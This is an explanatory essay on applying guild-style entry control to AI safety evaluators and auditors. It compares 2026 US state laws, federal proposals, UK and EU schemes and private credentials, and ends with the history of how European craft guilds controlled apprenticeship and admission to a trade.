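# Guild-style control of entry to AI safety evaluation and auditing

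## What does it mean to control entry to the AI evaluator trade?

Under guild-style control of entry, the established members of a trade decide who may join it, train the newcomers and set the methods of work. Medieval craft guilds, which were associations of masters in one trade and town, held such powers by law. Craft unions, whose members shared one skill, later sought some of the same powers over training and hiring, and the licensing boards of modern professions partly resemble guilds. Several bodies now want to certify or license the people who test AI systems, and laws passed in 2026 have begun to specify who may audit those systems. Guild-like rules might make these people better at their work, or might mostly keep newcomers out and settle methods too soon, depending largely on what the rules contain and who runs them.

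### What evaluators and auditors do

An AI safety evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model, or a developer's claims about its safety, for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. An AI auditor is an outside party that checks an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and signs a report. AI assurance, which includes both evaluation and audit, is the work of measuring whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. People in the field use these words loosely. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?*. Several with experience in fields like finance wanted to keep "audit" for its precise regulatory meaning, while others found it a useful label when talking to clients.

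A capability test measures what a model can do. An evaluator might give a model a set of hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Models with safeguards refuse many such requests, and an evaluator learns nothing about ability from a refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists a version of the model with minimal safeguards among the things a developer may hand over.

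In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to persuade the version of the model that the public will get to help with a harmful task, such as making a weapon. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to try hard to break the safeguards, since surviving a weak attempt is little evidence that a safeguard works. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then addressed.

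A compliance audit examines an organisation's conduct. Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to run a round of tests before every release. The auditor asks for the test logs, approval emails and release dates, interviews the staff responsible, and reports whether the company kept its promise. The auditor may never run the model. In practice the kinds of work overlap. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and an auditor can't check for bias without measuring the algorithm's output.

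These jobs need different people. The interviewees in *Going pro?* named three areas of knowledge (technical, legal, and corporate risk management) and thought any one person was unlikely to know all three in depth. They preferred teams of specialists, which fit poorly with any entry rule that examines people individually.

Evaluators also differ in how independent they are of the company whose products they assess. Groves and colleagues call work first-party when a company assesses its own products, second-party when it contracts an outside provider to do so, and third-party when the reviewers have no contract with it, for instance because a government appointed them. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly. They ask that auditors have no direct financial stake in the company, but they allow the company to pay them. Outsiders with privileged access generally work under negotiated,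 confidential contracts with the company, so much of what the field calls third-party assessment is second-party work by Groves and colleagues' definition.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives the usual reasons for wanting outsiders: fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that developers also bring in outsiders when they lack specialists or staff. These outsiders mostly design tests and add capacity. A loosely drafted rule for auditors would cover them too, though it isn't obvious that it should.

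### The ladder of entry rules

*Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) set out three levels of control over an occupation: registration, certification and licensing. Official guides in the United States still use these levels.

Registration requires practitioners to put their names on an official list, which is open to anyone. Friedman's example is numbering taxis so that a passenger who is robbed can later identify the driver. A register of AI auditors would help a regulator find whoever signed a faulty report, but a buyer couldn't use it to judge an auditor's skill.

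Certification adds a test of competence. People who pass may use a title, but others may still do the same work without it. When Friedman wrote, anybody in most American states could be an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put the letters CPA (certified public accountant) after their names.

Licensing makes it illegal to practise without permission, with a fine or jail as the penalty, so the law has to define exactly which work it reserves. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) cites criteria from Nebraska, under which licensing fits best when, among other conditions, a short, clear definition can distinguish the occupation from others. AI assurance would be hard to define this way, because Groves and colleagues could find no coherent set of activities in their interviews that matched the term. A ban broad enough to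 cover a careless auditor might also cover a graduate student who probes a public chatbot for dangerous answers and publishes the results.

Accreditation applies to organisations rather than people. An official body judges whether a firm is competent to test or certify. Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management systems against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation restricts entry only when a law or a large buyer reserves work for accredited firms, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might do this in their own purchasing. Accreditation suits team work better than a personal licence does, but the accreditor needs standards to judge firms against. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for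 England and Wales, gives the limited number and scope of present standards as the main drawback of accreditation.

The labels are unreliable. An American "certified nurse aide" must hold the certificate to do certain work in nursing homes, so the National Governors Association counts the job as licensed. Utah's office for reviewing licensing rules, OPLR (2025), has proposed a "mandatory certification", which is a licence with lighter paperwork. Friedman also observed that certification is often a stage on the way to licensing, and that many states had come to reserve more and more tasks for certified accountants. A voluntary certificate for AI auditors could become mandatory in practice, with no change in the law, if every developer and insurer insisted on it.

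### What makes control guild-style

A rule's place on the ladder shows how hard it is to enter the trade, but not who controls entry. Guild-style control has three parts: newcomers serve an apprenticeship under existing members, existing members judge who has learned enough to join, and the members' association has authority over methods, so a practitioner who works differently risks a penalty. An evaluators' guild might require two years at an established testing organisation, have a panel of senior evaluators assess each candidate, and set rules for how members must run capability tests.

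Each part can exist without the others. A state can require a written examination but no apprenticeship, and an association can train people for years without controlling how they work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose a form of admission control, an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. Yet they would let unaccredited people work on audits in limited roles, and they warn that standardisation should not "lock in immature practices". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* resembles a guild even less. It asks a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and support a skills framework, and leaves a certification or registration scheme for later.

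Controls on entry have the most effect when one body holds them all. *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest*, an article that draws on the health professions, describes how professions have sought exclusive control of state licensing, certification by their own associations and the accreditation of schools, and have often combined the three into a single system. A candidate rejected under such a system has nowhere else to train or apply for credentials.

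Either the state or the trade can control entry, and one statute can combine the two. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, member states designate the organisations, called notified bodies, that assess certain high-risk systems. In a guild, the members choose who may enter the trade. American licensing boards often combine the two forms by giving state power to practitioners, which Friedman called "essentially the medieval guild kind of regulation". He cited the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who had found that licensed practitioners held every seat on 75 per cent of the country's licensing boards.

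American antitrust law offers one way to tell the two apart. By statute, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, and other dentists elected them. In a 2015 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held that such a board shares the state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be active in the market. By the same test, the trade would control entry to AI evaluation if working evaluators controlled the body that admits evaluators, unless someone outside the trade examined its decisions and could overturn them.

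AI developers already act as gatekeepers to evaluation because they decide who gets early or deep access to their models. According to Brundage and colleagues, only a select few evaluators get such access, and most have the same access as any customer. The realistic alternative to a guild is therefore a trade in which the companies being tested have much of the say over who evaluates them. Some evaluators can operate without developers' approval. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be a pity but would not threaten the group's existence.

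### Three tests for an entry rule

**Does the rule raise competence?** It does if people produce better audits under the rule than they would without it. When OPLR reviews an occupation, it asks what harm a well-meaning but untrained person would be likely to cause. If that person would cause little harm, compulsory training has little to correct. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring quality by whether a separate auditor with equivalent access can repeat an audit, and whether auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Agreement is imperfect evidence, however, since evaluators who all trained in one place may agree because they share a blind spot.

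**Whom does it keep out?** Entry control is meant to keep out incompetent evaluators, but it also keeps out capable people who cannot afford a long apprenticeship or who live far from the few organisations that offer one. Brundage and colleagues point to academic researchers, including graduate students, as a large pool with many of the skills an audit needs. A compulsory term at an established firm could exclude many of them. Many experts also own shares in leading AI companies, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule would protect independence but exclude people with useful expertise. A regulator who counts only failed candidates will miss those who never applied.

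Controlling entry can lock in methods before anyone has proven them. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and Groves and colleagues report no shared agreement on best practice. AI abilities also change within months, much faster than traditional standards, which change over years. An entry rule can lock in methods without mentioning them, because examiners have to mark some answers right and apprentices pick up their masters' habits along with the skill. Rules of conduct carry less of this risk. A duty to disclose who paid for an audit, or to record the procedure so that another auditor can repeat it, makes sense whichever techniques auditors end up using.

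A rule may do well by one measure and badly by another. For example, a hard examination in today's techniques could raise the standard of work this year but hold it back three years from now. Economists have modeled a related tradeoff between the quality and the number of practitioners.

### The case for and the case against

The first argument for controlling entry is that buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Groves and colleagues find that companies have little evidence by which to tell a good assurance provider from a bad one. If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, the report also reads just as it would for a safe model. The market may not weed out weak auditors, since a developer under pressure to release may prefer a lenient one, and the people a bad audit puts at risk are often not party to the contract. Friedman, who opposed licensing even for doctors, accepted that harm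 to third parties was the main argument for it, and gave the example of an incompetent physician who causes an epidemic. An error in evaluating a model that could help someone make a weapon could also harm third parties. The argument for having the trade itself control entry is that people outside it may be unable to tell whether an evaluation was sound, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough people who could.

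The case against controlling entry is that the people who set the requirements gain from making them stricter. Friedman noticed that the demand for licensing comes from the trade and rarely from customers it has cheated, because the trade's members care a great deal about the rules while each customer cares only a little. In North Carolina, for example, dentists earned substantial fees from whitening teeth, and so did eight of the ten people on their board in the period at issue. When cheaper competitors without dental training arrived, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent out at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, many warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the competitors left the market. The Federal Trade Commission later cited extensive evidence that the service was safe. AI evaluators have similar interests,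 however sincere they are about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes accreditation, lists among its authors staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which test AI models, though the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. To guard against capture, it proposes that people from outside both the AI industry and the auditing trade have significant representation on the board of the body that would oversee auditors.

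## Who may audit AI systems today, and who decides?

California, Illinois and Virginia passed laws about AI auditing in 2026. California will require auditors to register and will separately let them apply for an official designation. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire a competent auditor every year, and Virginia ordered a study. None of these laws requires an auditor to pass an examination or serve an apprenticeship. The main duties in California and Illinois begin in 2028 and 2029, so for now almost anyone in the United States can sell an AI audit. Members of Congress have proposed a federal licence, which would be much stricter.

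### California's compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, California will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Earlier versions of the bill would have required auditors to "enroll" from 2027 and barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

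AB 1405 covers audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Someone who checks for a client whether it ran the tests a state law requires clearly has to register, while a graduate student who probes a public chatbot and publishes the results doesn't. Safeguard tests are harder to classify, because California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An outside evaluator who tests a safeguard described in that framework may therefore be assessing a control needed for compliance. The bill doesn't settle the question, though the agency can adopt regulations.

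To register, an auditor gives the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The auditor may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes the filing with a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. It may charge no more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

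This is registration in Friedman's sense, since anyone who files the information and pays the fee can join. AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to have, together, the knowledge and skills for it, including any specialised expertise. That suits mixed teams of specialists, but nobody checks the team's competence in advance. A buyer who wants to know whether a registered auditor is competent will have to read its operating procedure and judge.

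The independence rules bar an auditor from taking an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. An auditor also may not assess a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client, or assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People who move between AI companies and testing organisations would be barred from some audits but could still work on others.

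The law requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, to the extent that such standards are available. An auditor can use its own technique until a suitable standard exists but must then follow the standard, so the organisations that write standards will gain influence over how auditors work. The law's examples of these organisations include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and professional accountancy bodies. An auditor's report must also describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the access or evidence the auditor had.

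Any member of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the register for a violation after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Although the register is easy to join, removal would have the same effect as losing a licence, because unregistered auditors can't perform covered audits.

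AB 1405 sets different terms for accountants. A registered auditor licensed by the California Board of Accountancy, or a firm with the board's permit, counts as meeting the independence and competence rules if it follows the accountancy profession's own rules. These are the state's accountancy law and the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A similar clause applies to the contents of the audit report, provided the report addresses the required subjects. Accountants must still register and file the same disclosures as other auditors, although the legislature's summary of the law loosely describes an exemption from reporting information to the agency.

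A reasonable case for these clauses is that accountants already work under independence rules, and a second set would add cost without obviously making them more independent. But the clauses also cover competence, and an accounting licence is weak evidence that a firm can tell whether a model's safeguards work. The profession's code has its own competence requirement, but its effect depends largely on how strictly anyone applies it to AI work. The agency can also adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, without a new statute. On a plain reading of the clauses, accountants who follow their own profession's rules would count as meeting those standards too, so they might not have to take a test if the agency introduced one for AI auditors.

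Complaints against accountants also take a different route. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the accountant and the accountancy board, which investigates under its existing procedures and reports back. The board is a state body inside the Department of Consumer Affairs, not a private association judging its own members, but specialists in accounting regulation would still decide complaints about AI audits. The law doesn't expressly protect accountants from removal from the register, and it leaves unclear what happens if the agency and the board disagree.

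### California's voluntary designation

California's other law lets the same agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria, and to develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It sets no deadline for designating any IVOs.

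An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, how the applicant assesses risk, whether it has enough technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the parties it assesses. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Grounds for suspending an IVO include false statements in its application, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

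Designation works much like accreditation, although the law's definition of an auditor also includes individuals. Only those designated may use the title of IVO, but others may do the same work. SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A developer might want an audit anyway, because one that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't decide the case. An IVO that conducts covered audits will also need to register under AB 1405 from 2029.

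The agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards and develop the criteria. Including rivals makes it harder for one company to write criteria that suit only itself, but it is less effective against interests that all developers share, such as cheap and undemanding audits. The groups only advise, and they report their findings to the legislature through the agency. Working evaluators have no reserved seats. The agency consults them "as appropriate", alongside universities, consumer groups, labour groups and others, so the evaluators' trade doesn't control admission here.

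Legislators dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety from SB 813 before the bill became law, but some accounts of the bill describe the commission. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes a mid-2026 version that included both the commission and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the minimum requirements. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists amendments on five dates between June and August. The commission might have built up its own experts. Under the final law, a general-purpose agency has to judge specialists, so the working groups' advice matters more.

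SB 813 also gives the agency two instructions that could conflict. The agency must regularly revise its criteria as technology and best practice change, which should help keep old methods from becoming compulsory. It must also align its procedures, as far as practicable, with existing professional audit and assurance standards. Those standards are a sensible guide to record-keeping and independence, but less obviously to testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

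### Illinois leaves the choice to the developer

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits, but it has no procedure for admitting auditors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that first qualifies after 1 January 2028 has 90 days to comply.

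In Illinois, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The state issues no certificate and keeps no list of approved auditors, so the developer initially decides whether a firm qualifies.

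The wording about experience is odd because it concerns whether a firm has worked with experts before, which is easier to check than whether the firm does good work. A large consultancy that has hired a few safety researchers on contract could cite that experience. A new firm founded by excellent researchers might have more trouble showing it, depending on how a court reads "experience employing". The state doesn't restrict entry directly, but a cautious developer would have reason to choose the established firm.

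Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that few candidates will qualify in the short term. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The firm suggests that developers also consider auditors from neighbouring fields, such as cybersecurity, who could learn about frontier models before 2028. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) calls AI safety auditing a profession that does not exist. That seems a little too strong, because both kinds of worker exist and the shortage is of organisations that combine them.

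The Illinois law addresses catastrophic risk, but the audit it requires is mainly a compliance audit, with no duty to test the model. The auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and must assess the developer's internal controls. The report must name the people involved, explain the methods, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, which gives outsiders some chance to notice a weak audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

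New York may follow. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a New York State Assembly bill introduced on 29 July, would provide for third-party verification of developers' compliance with the state's transparency and safety rules.

### Proposals to license auditors

Virginia considered licensing IVOs but postponed the decision. The original bill, HB 797, as summarised by VPAP (2026), a tracker of Virginia politics, would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs with help from a new AI safety advisory board. The version that passed only directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, and it examines licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The law set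 a deadline of 1 November 2026 for its report.

The most demanding proposal is federal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would require anyone seeking to act as an independent verification organization (IVO) to get a licence from the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and twice a year after that.

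An applicant would submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it would make developers correct problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the director would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant audits reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is very hard to show that a testing method ensures this, so a director who took the wording literally might license nobody.

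The federal draft's independence test is also broader than California's, which mainly covers ties between an auditor and the company it audits. The draft's test covers ties to the AI industry as a whole, and IVOs would have to report their funding sources. A testing organisation that earns most of its income from several developers could therefore pass California's test but fail the federal one, depending on the regulations. But the draft also has developers retain the IVOs that audit them, so the regulations would have to explain how an IVO can depend on developers for income and remain independent of the industry.

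The U.S. House of Representatives draft addresses the danger of fixing methods too early. An IVO would lose its licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This would give IVOs a reason to update their methods, whereas a guild could punish members for departing from the usual ones. The director would decide whether to revoke a licence, with advice from expert panels, which would need members able to recognise an obsolete method.

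A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, is now before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four other members of the House. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still defines an IVO as a licensed body. According to a summary by BillTrack50, only "very large" frontier developers would need ongoing assessments by IVOs, and the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it had gone no further by early September.

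The bill could displace the Illinois audit if it passed. Illinois law already lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated, provided those rules include audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 sets the nearest deadline for hiring an auditor, 31 December 2026. It doesn't define an auditor, so a developer can choose an accounting firm, a safety research group, or a consultancy with little experience in accounting or safety research. Auditors don't even have to join a list, so the accord falls below registration, the lowest rung on Friedman's ladder.

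The order of the deadlines could make the firms hired first into incumbents, with later rules written around them, even if nobody intends it. The accord's deadline comes a year before the Illinois audit requirement and two years before California's register. Firms that developers hire this month will have a record of AI audits by the time Illinois requires demonstrated competence, and California's agency must consider existing practice when it writes its criteria for IVOs.

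### Britain and the European Union

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 compares three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the organisations they work for. A scheme for individuals needs agreement on what a competent person knows, while the other two are limited by the shortage of standards. The government thought a regulated professional body might be premature in such a young field, and left the preparatory work to its consortium. Britain currently has no general register or licence for AI auditors.

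The European Union's AI Act reserves only some assessment work for outside organisations, called notified bodies. Companies that sell high-risk systems must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements. For many uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the company can make that assessment itself. A notified body must assess certain biometric systems, particularly where the company hasn't fully applied the recognised European standards, and AI in some products, such as medical devices, that already need outside assessment. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them.

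To become a notified body, an organisation applies to an authority in its own country. It must show that it has competent staff and is independent of the companies it assesses, and it may not advise on the systems it is assessing. An accreditation certificate helps its application. The Commission and other member states can object to the designation. Bodies already designated under other EU product laws may reuse their documents, which saves established testing firms some effort, but they must still meet the Act's requirements. For the assessments it covers, this process is close to licensing organisations. The state controls admission, and the European standards bodies have most of the influence over methods.

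### Private credentials

Two private schemes matter because public rules can rely on them. For example, AB 1405 puts an auditor's certifications on the public register, where buyers will see them.

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets out what accreditors such as UKAS should look for in firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of the firms' auditors. It adds to a general standard for certifiers of management systems, so firms that already certify quality or information security already meet many of the requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has orderly procedures, but it is little evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous.

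ISACA, an international association of information technology auditors, offers individuals a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must pass an examination and already hold a recognised audit credential, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor or a qualification as a public accountant. The Certified Information Systems Auditor credential normally requires five years of relevant work, some of which education can replace. Candidates therefore serve something like an apprenticeship in ordinary auditing before they can earn the AI credential.

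Of these schemes, ISACA's is closest to a guild in how it admits members, because a trade association sets the examination and accepts only people from established audit professions. Unlike a guild, ISACA can't stop anyone else from working. A researcher who has spent years testing models for dangerous abilities but has no audit credential can't earn the certificate, though she can keep testing models without it. She would be worse off if developers or regulators began to treat the certificate as proof of competence under a rule like the one in Illinois.

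The table compares the schemes. It leaves out Virginia, which has only ordered a study.

| Scheme | Who admits | On what test | What is reserved to members | Who writes the methods | Which incumbents get easier terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (registration, from 2029) | Government Operations Agency | None; auditors file disclosures and pay a fee | Covered AI audits | The auditor, within recognised standards where these exist | Licensed accountants, on independence, competence, reports and complaints |
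| California SB 813 (voluntary designation; criteria due by 2028) | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, staff, independence and handling of conflicts | The title of IVO | The applicant proposes them; the agency sets criteria with advice from working groups | None by name, though criteria should align with existing audit standards |
| Illinois SB 315 (compulsory audit, from 2028) | The developer that hires the auditor | Demonstrated competence, including experience with safety experts | The annual audit | The auditor, within generally accepted auditing standards | None by name; the experience test favours established firms |
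| Great American AI Act draft (licensing, not law) | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Twice-yearly audits of large developers | The applicant, with the director's approval | None |
| White House accord (deadline 31 December 2026) | The developer that hires the auditor | None | Nothing | Unspecified | None by name; early hires gain experience |
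| UK roadmap (no entry rule yet) | Nobody | None | Nothing | Existing standards bodies; a consortium works on ethics and skills | None |
| EU notified bodies (close to licensing) | National authorities, subject to objections | Competence and independence | Outside assessment of certain high-risk systems | Mainly European standards bodies | Bodies designated under other EU product laws can reuse documents |
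| ISO/IEC 42006 (accreditation) | National accreditors | Assessment of the firm against the standard | Accredited status | International standards committees | Firms that already certify other management systems |
| ISACA's AI audit certificate (certification) | ISACA | An examination, plus an earlier audit credential | The title | ISACA sets the examination | Only holders of recognised audit credentials can enter |

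## How did craft guilds decide who could practise?

Craft guilds spread across Europe from about 1100, and by the thirteenth century anyone who wanted to practise a craft independently in most European towns needed a guild's permission. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) finds that English and Dutch guilds began to weaken around 1500, while most others kept their influence into the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century. Guild members were masters, who ran their own workshops. Their employees worked in the craft without belonging to the guild.

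### From apprentice to master

*Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) uses the autobiography of Thomas Gent, a printer from Ireland, to describe how he took the English version of the route into a guild. He began an apprenticeship in Dublin, then ran away to England in 1710 and went on to London. In 1713 he completed the seven years of training that English law required, which must have included his time in Dublin. His London master, Midwinter, helped him find odd jobs and then a place with a printer in York. Gent later returned to London, and in 1717 he joined the Stationers' Company, the guild of the city's booksellers.

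An apprenticeship began with an indenture, a contract that bound the apprentice to a master for a fixed term. In London the apprentice signed it, officials recorded it, and he swore an oath to serve. Under the usual terms, described in *Rules and Reality* (Minns and Wallis, 2009), the master taught the apprentice and took him into his household. In return the apprentice worked, normally without wages, and accepted limits on his entertainment and his freedom to marry. Some families also paid the master a negotiated fee, called a premium. Many London masters first took a boy on trial for up to six months.

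The premium gave a dishonest master a reason to drive his apprentice away and keep the money. London's city court reduced that risk. Wallis found in *Labour, law and training in early modern London* that the court released apprentices from their indentures almost automatically and let them recover part of the premium, depending on who was at fault and how long they had served. Between 3 and 8 per cent of apprentices obtained a release.

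After their term, apprentices worked as journeymen, trained workers whom masters paid by the day. Many guilds required journeymen to work a minimum number of years, often with capped wages and compulsory travel between towns. English apprenticeships were longer than those in many other countries, and Minns and Wallis think they often combined experiences that were split into two stages elsewhere in Europe.

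Many guilds then tested the candidate's skill by having him make a masterpiece, which they used to judge whether he was fit to be a master. The judges would soon compete with him, and they could stop him without finding any fault in his work. In Vienna in 1757, the guild refused to examine the masterpiece of a stonemason named Franz Strickner. He had taken over a master's workshop on condition that he look after the master's widow and marry the master's granddaughter. When Strickner petitioned the city council, the guild answered that the granddaughter had died years before and that the widow had enough money to live on without his help. The guild wanted the workshop to go to a local master's son, but the records don't show who won.

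London put more weight on time served. An apprentice who wanted to become a freeman of the city, with the right to trade on his own account, needed his master to swear that he had served the full indenture. If the master lied, both could lose their freedom of the city.

The last step was an admission fee, sometimes a very large one. In sixteenth-century Paris the grocers' guild charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. In the eighteenth century the Paris furriers' lowest rate, for masters' sons, was higher still. Ogilvie quotes a nineteenth-century Spaniard who said that the guild's door opened "only with a silver key". These fees are individual cases, not averages. Discounts for relatives were common. The coopers of Antwerp, for example, charged other entrants 1.3 to 2.7 times as much as members' sons.

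Relatives could often skip the training requirement too. According to Ogilvie, the Paris goldsmiths in the mid-eighteenth century admitted fewer than half of their new masters through an apprenticeship. A third were masters' children who had not served one, and a quarter entered through privileges, which well-off candidates could buy. Ogilvie concludes that guilds had an incentive to certify members' relatives whatever their skill. But Prak and colleagues point out that in many places outside England, a master who trained his son at home didn't have to register him as an apprentice. Some of the masters' children had therefore probably spent years in a workshop, though this is less likely for the people who bought their way in.

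### What made the ban hold

These requirements had force because outsiders could not legally do the work. The ban usually came from a charter or ordinance issued by the town or the ruler, and Ogilvie's *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* describes obtaining such exclusive rights as the one purpose all European craft guilds shared. Guilds also enforced unwritten privileges that were supposedly common knowledge, and therefore quarrelled constantly with neighbouring trades over the boundaries between their crafts.

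Guild officers could search workshops and inspect goods, but they relied heavily on public courts to punish offenders. In 1669 a German town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's average annual wage because he had let a female servant weave. In 1742 another court jailed a villager's wife for dealing in foreign nails, after the local nailsmith complained. A Bohemian court even punished customers, fining three villagers in 1662 for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

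In Ogilvie's account, rulers enforced the ban in exchange for a share of the guild's rents, meaning the extra income that members earned because others could not compete. Keeping that support was expensive. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings every year between 1598 and 1760 on lobbying and conflicts with outsiders.

The goldsmiths of Paris had an especially close and uneasy relationship with the state because the production of precious metalwork was tied to tax collection. Getty describes them as the most strictly regulated of the city's six leading guilds. Its *Parisian Goldsmiths* records that in 1723 the guild appointed the goldsmith Pierre Le Roy to organise its accumulated rules. The guild chose one of its own officers so that it could defend its rights against the tax administrators and the head of the police.

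The authorities could also withdraw the privileges they granted. In the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch, butchers privately owned a fixed number of stalls in the meat hall. By the later eighteenth century, every member of their guild was the son or son-in-law of a member, and the guild admitted some of them as toddlers. In 1770 the commander of the local garrison complained that the butchers overcharged his soldiers, and the town opened the market to outsiders. Three years later the guild protested that the newcomers were undercutting its members with poor-quality meat. It got its privileges back on condition that its members kept their prices down.

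No guild could catch every illegal producer. Some worked in suburbs and villages beyond its reach, and in 1706 unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with sums worth one or two years of a journeyman's wages. Some historians have cited such evasion to argue that guild privileges had no real economic effect. Ogilvie replies that people would not have spent so much to get around rules that didn't matter. That seems right, although we can't tell from the bribes how much the rules raised prices for everyone else.

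In London the ban had weakened by 1600. The city's guilds, known as companies, increasingly failed to stop citizens from practising any occupation they liked, so membership of a company could be a poor guide to a person's actual work. One exception was the Joiners' Company, whose members were largely working joiners, many of them furniture-makers (Lindey, 2013, *Apprenticeships in the London Joiners' Company 1640–1720*).

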